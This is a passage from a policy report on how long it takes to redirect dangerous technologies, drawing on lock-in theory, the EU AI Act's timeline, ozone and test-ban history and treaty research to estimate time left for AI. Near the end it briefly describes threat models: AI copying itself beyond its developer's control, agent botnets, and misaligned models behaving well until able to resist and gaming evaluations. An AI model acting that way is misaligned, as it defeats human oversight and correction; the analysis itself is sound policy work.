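Gregory Unruh's *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) combines economic and political explanations for continued reliance on fossil fuels. Unruh wanted to explain why governments did so little about climate change when some of the remedies seemed to save money, though some economists suspected hidden costs. Unruh argued that technologies and institutions grow up together into a "techno-institutional complex". For cars, this includes fuel stations, roads and traffic lights, and the public and private bodies that manage them. Governments often make the lock-in worse through subsidies.

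Unruh lists four sources of increasing returns: economies of scale, learning, networks of users, and expectations. As more people adopt a technology, users and producers become more confident that it will last, and they invest accordingly. Expectations are relevant to AI because they can change much faster than roads or power stations.

Lock-in does end, and Unruh calls it persistent rather than permanent. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's account of large systems beyond the momentum phase. How long lock-in lasts depends partly on what people have built. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues consider fossil fuels especially prone to lock-in because the equipment costs so much and lasts so long.

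### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow.

The dilemma makes delay worse than the sum of the four lags suggests. The later lags get longer while people wait to see the problem, because there is more to undo. In the example with technologies A and B, a delay of 50 buyers more than tripled the cost of switching. A forecast of response time should therefore account for how the length of the correction depends on when it starts.

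Collingridge's remedy was to keep choices reversible rather than rely on better forecasting. He thought people should expect to be wrong, and so prefer technologies they can correct quickly and cheaply, keep alternatives alive, and avoid depending too much on one design. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, who reviewed his work in 2018, valued these ideas but thought he needed to say more about who takes part in such choices and who is accountable for them. This gap is serious in a race, because a company that keeps its options open pays for them itself while everyone benefits. A few choices also can't be made reversible. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall the copies.

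### What the money spent on AI would resist

AI developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe this as a bet that computing power will continue to matter. Martin cites a spending projection of up to 2.5% of American GDP, which would be roughly $800 billion in 2027. With so much of the economy's investment going into one industry, a government that fears a recession has its own reason to keep the spending going. This shared interest between industry and government begins to look like the complex that Unruh describes.

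But how much an asset hinders a change of direction depends on what people want to change. A data centre is unusually easy to put to another use, whereas an oil refinery can do little except refine oil. The chips that train a frontier model can also run existing models for customers, train small models for medicine, or test other AI systems for dangerous behaviour. If the aim of AI development changed, most of the hardware could stay where it was, much as PC owners kept their machines when they moved to Windows.

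Slowing down is harder. The chips would still have work, but perhaps not enough to earn back what the companies spent, and the companies would still have to repay their loans. A long halt would be harder still, because it would leave the largest sites without the training runs that justified their size. Even so, AI chips are a shorter-lived obstacle than a coal plant, because they become outdated within a few years. Puffert calls the durability of equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. The buildings and power supplies last much longer, but they have other uses.

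Skills are only partly an obstacle, because many of the people who make models more capable could work on making them safer, as they would under Irving's proposal for a unilateral pause. Taking away the leading AI systems would be extremely unpopular, since at least 700 million people were using them every week by early 2026, but a pause in building more powerful systems would leave the existing ones running.

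The strongest resistance probably comes from expectations of growth. Nobody would value Anthropic or OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars for their present products alone. Shareholders, lenders and employees with stock are all counting on that growth. They might accept a change of direction if the companies kept growing. But if growth slowed, they would lose money immediately, before anyone could show them what disaster the change had prevented.

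Reusable hardware also has a drawback, because a company that can easily switch a data centre from frontier training to safety research can just as easily switch it back. So AI might be fairly quick to redirect but also quick to return to its earlier direction, and an agreement would have to hold with little lock-in to support it.

### Veto players

Laws, by contrast, are hard to change because several people or bodies usually have to agree. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy a "veto player". A new American law normally needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Most EU laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the member states vote.

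Suppose we measure the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10, and present law is at 2. Each veto player has an ideal level and will accept any new law that is closer to it than the present one. A player whose ideal is 5 will accept anything between 2 and 8. A player whose ideal is 7 will accept anything above 2. These two could agree on any law between 2 and 8. But if a third player's ideal is 1, no stricter law can pass. Adding veto players never makes change easier, and change usually gets harder as they disagree more.

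Suppose that bad news about AI gradually changes the third player's mind. While this player's ideal rises from 1 to 2, the law cannot move. When the ideal reaches 3, laws up to 4 become possible, and when it reaches 5, laws up to 8 do. Someone who watched only the law would see no change for years and then a large one, even though opinion had been changing throughout.

Redirecting a technology race is also harder because each country has its own veto players, and a correction needs the agreement of enough of them in every leading country. A treaty must also be ratified, which can take years. Slowness can be useful, however. Amodei grants in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that governments have "grave powers" and that it is usually best not to use them too hastily.

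### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a fuller explanation of why policy so often stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly, using the idea of punctuated equilibrium, borrowed from the study of fossils. Politicians can attend to only a few matters at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists in agencies, committees and industry, who usually like things as they are. Problems build up until an event, or a new way of looking at the matter, draws general attention to them. Then people who had never taken an interest demand action, and the change can be very large because the problem has been growing for years.

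American nuclear power was one of their main cases. For years a small group of officials, legislators and companies promoted it with little interference. When critics got a hearing in the courts, the states and other congressional committees, the group lost control of the issue and political support for nuclear power fell away.

One theory can predict both long delay and fast change. Suppose the need for new policy grows by 1 unit a year. A government that responded steadily would make a change of 1 every year. One that acted only when the backlog reached 8 would do nothing for seven years and then make a change of 8. After eight years, both would have made the same total change. A higher threshold would mean a longer wait and a larger change.

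Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues looked for this pattern in American federal spending since the Second World War. They found far more tiny yearly percentage changes, fewer moderate ones and far more huge ones than in a normal distribution. The changes should roughly follow a normal distribution if a government adjusts each budget in proportion to many small, independent pieces of news. In such a distribution, about one change in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average, but changes that large were much more common in the budgets. Researchers have since found similar distributions in other countries. In 2003, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen found that the pattern is stronger where it takes more effort to act. For example, it is stronger in budgets and laws than in election results.

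This is good evidence that governments respond in bursts, but it is little help in predicting the next one, because the distribution pools thousands of decisions without identifying which issue will jump or when. Years of inaction on AI are therefore not evidence that a large response must be close, or that it can never come. Some of the largest percentage changes also come from small programmes, where a modest sum can double a budget.

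A burst of attention like the one in Washington in autumn 2026 mainly shortens the decision lag. It may even lengthen the implementation lag if legislators rush to write rules that nobody is ready to enforce.

### The EU AI Act as a measured case

We can put dates to some of these lags using the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The later dates in the table reflect amendments made in 2026, which *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* sets out.

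| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval, after Parliament's vote in March | 3 years 1 month |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few practices apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models begin to apply | 4 years 3 months |
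| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies generally | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

The decision took about three years, and putting it into practice will take another four. Counting from the proposal leaves out at least fourteen months in which the Commission knew there was something to regulate, since it had published a white paper on AI in February 2020. The effect lag adds more time, and nobody can measure it yet for rules that do not apply until 2027 or 2028.

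The technology changed during that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal, which had sorted AI systems mainly by their use. A system with so many uses fits poorly into such a scheme, and the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Amodei, AI models took only four years to go from barely writing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code that the big AI companies use. The Act took longer than that to get from proposal to general application.

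The amendments moved much faster than the original law. The Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and they became law in 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk systems by twelve to sixteen months. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the package as deregulatory and as a response to sharper competition between states. The EU could act quickly once the veto players agreed, but they agreed to delay the rules, so a sudden change of policy can also move a country away from a correction.

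The three years it took to decide on the Act are a reasonable guide to ordinary lawmaking in one place, but a poor guide to what several rival powers could do together, or to what any of them could do in a crisis. The Act is a long law about many uses of AI, and a short emergency measure on training the largest models might pass much sooner. Redirecting the AI race could also take longer, because the EU needed only its own institutions to agree, and few of the leading AI companies are European. Its legislators were also not trying to slow progress towards more capable AI, which would have met stronger opposition.

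### Does regulation always lag?

Acting sooner also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the rules can become locked in as well as the technology. Companies build compliance departments around a bad rule, officials make careers of enforcing it, and repealing it may take the legislature years, as passing it did.

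Amodei's essay describes being in this position. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic already expected that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. It therefore supported only transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he considered the risks "clearly here" and called for compulsory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous models. He worried that the first official steps were at least a year behind the technology. He added that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

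Amodei runs a company that these laws would regulate, so he is not a neutral judge of which ones came too early. But his account shows a problem with waiting for clear evidence. If legislators start work only when the danger is definite, the decision lag begins only after the recognition lag has ended. Amodei proposes regulating the dangers now emerging and laying foundations for a faster response to the next ones. That would help if the foundations were in place, but he still thinks it unwise to write the stricter rules that more dangerous models might need.

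Other specialists share his worry about speed. Ojanen and colleagues questioned 29 European experts on AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024, and 81% of those who answered in the first round thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. The sample was small and included hardly anyone from industry. One participant said that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed and premature.

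Another participant argued that regulation does not always lag, because the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, are technology neutral. The expert said these laws set out what society expects, and new technologies have to conform, "not the other way around". This is only one person's comment, but one case gives it some support. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR, which dates from 2016, to order a temporary stop to the service's handling of Italians' data. The authority needed no new law, so there was almost no decision lag.

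The AI Act fits the argument less well, since general-purpose models overtook it despite its general categories. Even when a law already covers a new technology, someone still has to apply it. Other participants in the survey thought that ChatGPT was hardly compatible with the GDPR and complained that this had had few consequences. Ojanen and colleagues also asked the experts how much each of six factors mattered for keeping the AI Act useful as AI changed. The experts rated enough resources for enforcement highest and updating the rules second, while a technology-neutral definition of AI tied for third.

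## How long did past changes of direction take?

People have redirected dangerous technologies before, and in six cases the dates are clear enough to measure how long it took. The table combines the recognition and decision lags because it is rarely clear when a government recognised a problem. The figure in brackets is the time since the date in the previous column.

| Case | First usable sign | Decision | In place | Effect |
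|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | June 1974: two chemists publish a warning | September 1987: Montreal Protocol (13 years) | January 1996: production ends in the US and Europe (8 years) | About 2040 to 2066: ozone returns to its 1980 level (44 to 70 years) |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | March 1954: fallout from an American test injures bystanders | August 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty (9 years) | October 1963: treaty in force (2 months) | Mid-1960s: fallout drops steeply (1 to 3 years) |
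| Biological weapons | November 1969: the US renounces them | April 1972: states sign a convention (2 years) | March 1975: convention in force (3 years) | Secret Soviet programme continues until about 1992 |
| Leaded petrol | October 1924: refinery workers die | December 1973: first US limits for health reasons (49 years) | July 2021: last country stops selling it (48 years) | Lead in people's blood falls within a few years of each country's cuts |
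| Recombinant DNA | July 1974: scientists ask for a moratorium | June 1976: US guidelines (2 years) | June 1976 | At once |
| German nuclear power | March 2011: Fukushima accident | June 2011: parliament votes to close all reactors (3 months) | April 2023: last reactors close (12 years) | At once for accidents, but the waste remains |

The time taken to reach a decision ranged from three months to 49 years, so an average would be much less useful than an explanation of what took the time.

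### The ozone layer

CFCs are gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, give a detailed chronology of what followed. Some of them worked on the treaty that restricted CFCs, so they know it first-hand but are inclined to admire it.

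Spray cans changed first. Aerosol makers attacked the two chemists, and a trade magazine suggested they were Soviet agents. But in 1975 SC Johnson, a maker of household sprays, gave up CFCs and advertised against the products that still contained them. Almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential uses in 1978. SC Johnson could stop alone without losing anything because the alternatives were much cheaper. An AI company that stopped alone would lose something, at least in the payoff table given earlier.

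Refrigeration took much longer to move away from CFCs. Manufacturers denied the science and said there were no safe alternatives. Most of Europe kept using CFCs, even in sprays.

Inattention caused part of the recognition lag. In 1981 research stations in Antarctica recorded ozone falling by about 20%, but none of the scientists published the readings or compared them with another station's. Japanese researchers reported the loss in 1984 without seeing its importance. The British Antarctic Survey raised the alarm in May 1985. The scientists who advised governments on ozone had not expected a hole over Antarctica, so they were not following the Antarctic reports closely.

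Twenty-eight months later, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole. They could agree this quickly partly because the first version required so little. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, it set a 50% cut from 1986 levels by 1999. Countries later tightened it with five amendments and six adjustments, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries for the extra cost of switching. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made holding out expensive, as the penalties for racing discussed earlier would.

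Substitutes made the cuts affordable, although industry had yet to bring many of them to market. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for about $1.50 a kilogram. That would add roughly a dollar to the cost of a refrigerator holding a quarter of a kilogram of coolant, not counting the cost of redesign. According to a timeline from the University at Albany, DuPont, a leading producer, agreed in March 1988 to phase out CFCs. The industry's biggest change of position therefore came six months after the treaty.

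The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer responds much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The recovery dates in the table come from a 2022 assessment, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) summarised in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA CSL's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

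Even now, one year's ozone hole is weak evidence of whether the correction is working. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026, *Ozone and UV Bulletin*). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026, *NOAA, NASA release measurements of 2026 ozone hole*). NOAA, a US agency, attributed the hole's size to unusual weather, and a NASA scientist estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

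The treaty exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators thought little would leak and this use would shrink. Instead, the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and leaks rose from an assumed 0.5% of production to about 3.6%. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study estimating that these leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

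The response took 13 years if we count until the treaty, almost 22 if we count until rich countries stopped production, and 92 if we count until the Antarctic ozone recovers.

### The test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached people on nearby atolls and the 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. People recognized the danger quickly, at least outside the governments doing the tests, and by early April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing.

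The decision took nine years, even though only three countries had the bomb at first. The main difficulty was checking that countries had stopped testing. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 stations on land, and some ships, could detect most tests. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three at most.

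Meanwhile, the three governments had stopped testing without a treaty. Their informal moratorium began in November 1958, less than five years after Bravo, and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders into trying again. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The negotiators banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, which seemed to need inspectors. Because they no longer had to agree on inspections, they finished in eleven days.

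Fallout soon declined, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and kept building new weapons. The treaty reduced fallout but did not redirect the arms race, so the nine years it took to reach are not a measure of how long the two superpowers needed to turn their race around.

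### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA. Thirteen months later a committee led by Paul Berg published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from tumour viruses, and as far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

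In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded much American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976. The scientists at Asilomar also wanted to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss needed more than a year to breed a suitable strain.

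Limits on recombinant DNA research came quickly because few laboratories could do the experiments, the researchers knew each other, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines. Hardly anyone had a product to lose, and waiting two years did little harm. The rivalry grew once there was something to win. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, competing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none.

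The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. Perhaps the precautions helped, but most biologists came to think that the original danger had been small. If so, the episode shows how fast a small profession can agree to a delay that requires little sacrifice. It gives much less evidence about giving up something valuable, and Berg and his colleagues wanted to continue recombinant DNA research safely, not to turn biology away from it.

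### What made the other cases fast or slow

Leaded petrol was the slowest case by far. Oil companies added lead to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive, but a federal committee decided in 1926 that there was no good reason to ban the petrol. Unlike the workers' deaths, the harm to everyone else was not visible, and for decades industry-paid scientists did much of the research. Alcohol could also stop knocking, so the delay was not due to a lack of substitutes.

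American regulators finally acted against leaded petrol in the 1970s, helped by the need to protect catalytic converters, which new cars needed to meet smog rules and which lead ruined. The lead in Americans' blood then fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly because of the change in petrol. Other countries had to make their own decisions. Most poorer countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, and Algeria was the last country to stop.

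The move away from biological weapons was slower than it looked. President Nixon gave them up in 1969 because they added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, and a treaty banning them was ready in less than three years, partly because it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Redirecting both main competitors therefore took at least 22 years from Nixon's decision.

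Germany made the quickest decision, but it was returning to an earlier plan. A 2002 law had set out a phase-out of nuclear power, which Angela Merkel's government postponed in 2010. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the same government reversed itself within months. Replacing the electricity took most of the next twelve years, and an energy crisis delayed the final closures by three and a half months. This was not the redirection of a race, because only one country had to agree and few others followed.

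Six cases are too few to separate the effects of a crisis, a substitute, visible harm, easy checking and a small number of actors, but they suggest that each affects a different lag. The missile crisis and Fukushima shortened the decision lag, but Fukushima did not bring replacement power stations into service any sooner. Cheap substitutes shortened the implementation lag, as they did for spray cans. The test ban negotiators disagreed for five years about how to check compliance. Leaving checks out of the biological weapons treaty saved time, but it meant that nobody could know whether countries had complied.

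### What 128 arms control treaties add

A larger set of treaties can show whether the biological weapons treaty was unusual. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts the agreements by how much oversight they have. In the group with the most, an independent body checks what states do. In the next group, states report on themselves, and in the one below that, they can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. The biological weapons treaty ranks above that group because it lets states consult each other.

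Treaties with independent checks have also become rare. States made 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026 without a successor. The decline may be partly because treaties already covered several of the main kinds of weapon by 2000. Even so, governments have had little recent practice in making the kind of agreement that rival AI developers would probably need.

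Wan and colleagues think that checks of this kind require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, studied ten treaties, and concluded that trust makes a treaty easier to reach but is not essential, because states act on their interests. The test ban fits Bennett's view better, because Kennedy and Khrushchev did not trust each other much and chose a ban that each could check alone.

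Governments can make a treaty faster by leaving out the states that object. In 2007, governments frustrated by vetoes at the UN began separate talks on cluster bombs, with a two-year deadline and voting instead of consensus. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Wan and colleagues recommend this method for autonomous weapons because, they argue, standards tend to spread. They may be right, but Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster bombs since the convention was agreed. A frontier AI agreement without the United States and China would also leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

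The second analysis, *Signed but Not Sealed* by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, measured the "ratification gap", the share of states that sign an agreement but never ratify it, which is the step that makes it legally binding on them. The gap is 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty and 27% for the Outer Space Treaty. The paper found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and how many verification methods an agreement has, whether it has procedures for disputes, or whether it involves two states or many. Agreements with tougher verification had a slightly smaller gap.

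This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty with serious inspections, but a two-day study that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap, which they say is based on other research and individual cases. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and in 1999 the Senate rejected one that would have extended the ban on nuclear tests to underground tests. That treaty dates from 1996, 42 years after Nehru's appeal, and 72 years after the appeal it is still not in force.

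Neither analysis measures how long agreements took. The database also contains only agreements that states reached, so it does not show how many attempts failed.

### Two forecasts from 2023

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to estimate how long an AI agreement would take. Guest imagined the United States and China regulating the training of the most dangerous AI models, with inspections of data centres and limits on chip exports. Such an agreement would first require a moment Guest described in *Risk awareness moments*, after which people worry enough about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. In this report's terms, that moment ends the recognition lag.

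Guest assumed that such a moment had come for officials and the public in both countries, and that campaigners were pushing hard for the agreement. Under those assumptions, Guest gave about a 40% chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. If they did, and no catastrophe came first, Guest expected a signed agreement about four years after the moment of awareness, with a 90% range of two to eight years. Guest also gave a 70% chance that countries would be following it, formally or informally, within six months of signing.

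The four years began as a weighted average of how long earlier agreements had taken:

| Kind of agreement | Average time | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 3.4 years | 10% |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 years | 20% |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 9.4 years | 20% |
| Agreements among several countries since 1945 | 2.9 years | 20% |
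| Security agreements among several countries since 1945, proposed by a great power | 3.2 years | 30% |

The average is 4.5 years, which Guest shortened slightly, mainly on the assumption that frightened governments would hurry. Inspection agreements have a fifth of the weight but raise the average by more than a year; without them it would be 3.3 years. They are also measured differently, from when a country joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty until its inspection agreement took effect. The other agreements are measured from the start of talks or the first written proposal until signature. Guest reasonably treated the figures as a rough guide.

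A companion forecast from the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated when the moment of awareness would come. It gave a 44% chance that the moment had already begun among American policy elites, and a somewhat higher chance for China. If it had not begun, the forecast gave a 60% chance that it would by 2026. Using Guest's figure of four years, it estimated at least a 40% chance of getting an agreement in time. But it relied on a survey of forecasts in which the middle estimate for AI that transforms the economy was 2045, so the 40% is too high for anyone who now expects such AI much sooner.

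Since then governments have signed non-binding declarations on AI safety at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, and his successor rescinded it in January 2025, less than 15 months later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment in which companies had carried out, on average, 53% of their voluntary commitments to the White House. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies called for a slower pace. The United States and China have not signed an agreement of the kind Guest described.

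It is hard to say whether this makes the forecasts wrong. If the moment of awareness came in 2023, Guest's range for a signature runs from 2025 to 2031, so there is still time for one. If it came in autumn 2026, the range runs from 2028 to 2034. The moment only makes extreme measures possible, so their absence does not prove that it never came. A better test would be an event anyone could observe, such as the opening of formal talks on limiting training runs.

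### How far do these times apply to AI?

People tend to remember successes, which makes corrections look quicker than they are. In a hypothetical example, people try to redirect ten technologies. Four attempts succeed, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, and the other six still haven't succeeded after 20. A historian who studied only the four successes would report an average of five years, but a new attempt with the same odds would have a 60% chance of taking more than 20.

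The research on treaties has this problem throughout. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their high rates of ratification and compliance, and Guest averaged agreements that countries had managed to conclude. Many of the successes were also easy. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from an American security think tank, found that states mostly succeed in banning weapons that are not very effective. For instance, they agreed to ban lasers that blind soldiers permanently but still allowed lasers that dazzle them temporarily. Frontier AI is a harder case because few people in government think it is useless.

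The dates are also biased in the other direction, overstating how long a change has to take, because in most cases nobody was hurrying. Negotiators in Moscow needed only eleven days to agree on a treaty once Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted one and had dropped the hardest part. If governments came to believe they had two years to deal with AI, they might do in months what usually takes them a decade.

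The starting date is also partly a choice. The ozone response took 13 years from the first warning but 28 months from the discovery of the hole. The test ban took nine years from Bravo and eight weeks from Kennedy's speech. Bennett found that diplomats usually spend years, sometimes decades, preparing definitions and ways of checking before formal treaty talks open, while they wait for the politics to change. For AI, the count could start in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", or in autumn 2026. Someone deciding what to do now needs to know how much work remains, and a short final negotiation is a poor guide to that unless somebody has already done the preparation.

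Very few of these cases were races between leading powers for something they all badly wanted. The closest are the test ban and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the main naval powers signed partly to avoid a costly arms race. They negotiated the treaty in under three months. It limited battleships, and the navies then competed to build cruisers, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground after the test ban. If an AI agreement limited large training runs because inspectors can find the big data centres they use, companies might also shift their efforts, towards getting better results from smaller runs.

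The lag between action and effect, at least, should be shorter for AI than it was for ozone. CFCs stay in the air long after the factories close, whereas a training run produces no more capability once it stops, although models whose weights are already public would remain in use. A halt would therefore work quickly, but a lasting solution could still take years of research into making advanced AI safe.

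AI compares worst with past cases on the availability of substitutes. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, so industry could replace the dangerous gas and keep the product. With frontier AI, the capability that customers and governments want may be the dangerous part. Narrower systems could replace it for some purposes, such as designing drugs, but a government that wants the most capable AI for its army will not see them as equivalent.

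If rivals reach a working agreement on AI at all, it therefore seems reasonable to expect it to take two to ten years from the point of general alarm. It could take less than a year if a crisis came when a draft was ready and each side could check the other's compliance without inspectors. Past cases offer no good way to estimate the chance that rivals never agree, and that chance may matter more than whether an agreement would take three years or six.

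## How much time is left before advanced AI is beyond redirecting?

Past cases suggest that rivals could agree on AI and act on the agreement within two to ten years of general alarm. Whether that is soon enough depends on the deadline. People who warn that time is running out have different deadlines in mind, and those deadlines could be years apart.

### Three possible deadlines

The deadline that forecasters discuss most is the arrival of AI that can do AI research without people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a Superhuman AI Researcher. Roughly, it is good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. AI could still be redirected on the day such a system arrives, since the computers would be in known buildings and a government could order a company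 to switch them off. But progress would no longer depend on human researchers, so AI would advance further during each month of negotiation than it did before.

Some of this danger would come before research is fully automated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion for the models of the time, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked a large speed-up in research before full automation.

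Another deadline is the arrival of AI that could resist correction, for instance by copying itself to computers its developer does not control. This is closer to a literal point of no return, because shutting down a data centre would not remove copies running elsewhere. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But the agents would also need a motive and an opportunity, and Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which the world could survive. He expected the scale of the damage to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

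Even if no AI ever resists human control, people could lose the ability to redirect AI because too many of them can build it. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train when it first appears, and better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost by two-thirds every year. After three years it costs about $37 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. An agreement among a few frontier developers would then do little to redirect AI.

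A correction can miss one of these deadlines and still meet another. A treaty in 2029 might come too late to keep people in charge of AI research but early enough to stop dangerous models from spreading.

### Why the harm may come after the deadline

An AI with aims its developers did not intend would have a reason to behave well until it could resist them successfully. Its behaviour would look the same just before and just after it became able to resist, and testing may not reveal the difference. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

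If AI capability spreads too widely, the harm may not appear right away. Someone can copy a model's weights in hours, and the first serious attack using the copy may come a year later.

People therefore need a warning sign before the harm occurs, and the most widely used one is the length of the tasks AI can complete.

### METR's time horizons

METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

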